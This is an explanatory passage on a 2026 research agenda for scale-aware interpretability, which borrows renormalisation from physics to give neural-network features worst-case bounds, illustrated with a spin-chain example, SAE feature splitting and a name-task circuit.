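*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes building scale into interpretability tools from the start. The agenda, which Rosas co-wrote, draws on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one and track how the governing quantities change.

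For example, suppose that neighbouring spins in a row of magnetic spins influence each other with strength *K*. Averaging over every second spin leaves a row of the same form with a new strength, *K′* = ½ ln cosh 2*K*. Repeating this from a starting strength of 1 gives 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, so distant spins are almost independent. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks.

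Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the coarse-graining that a network does itself, as it learns which details of its data to ignore, from the coarse-graining that an interpretability tool imposes. An SAE dictionary imposes a level of detail that depends on its size. As the dictionary grows, a latent for "scientist" can split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A good tool's level of detail would match the finest distinctions that the network has learned.

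The proposal starts with a behaviour to preserve and a tolerance for error, unlike a search for the highest EI. It should return a reduced set of features, their order of relevance and a limit on how much the discarded details can change the behaviour. In the name task, the behaviour could be the score gap between "Mary" and "John". The 26-head circuit reproduces 87% of that gap on average, but this average does not limit the error on the worst prompt. Greenspan and colleagues compare their aim with causal abstraction, to which they would add a scale, a path between levels and quantitative bounds.

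They plan two products: a toy model that shows how features combine across scales, as *Toy Models of Superposition* did for features that share neurons, and a general tool that would play the role of SAEs. Neither exists yet. They acknowledge that finding a network's natural scales is largely an empirical problem and that guarantees proven in simple cases may weaken in real models. They also warn of features that are "dangerously irrelevant", a physics term for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. A method that ranked features by their average contribution could discard such a feature, so the bound on discarded details is the most important part of the proposal for safety and probably the hardest to deliver.
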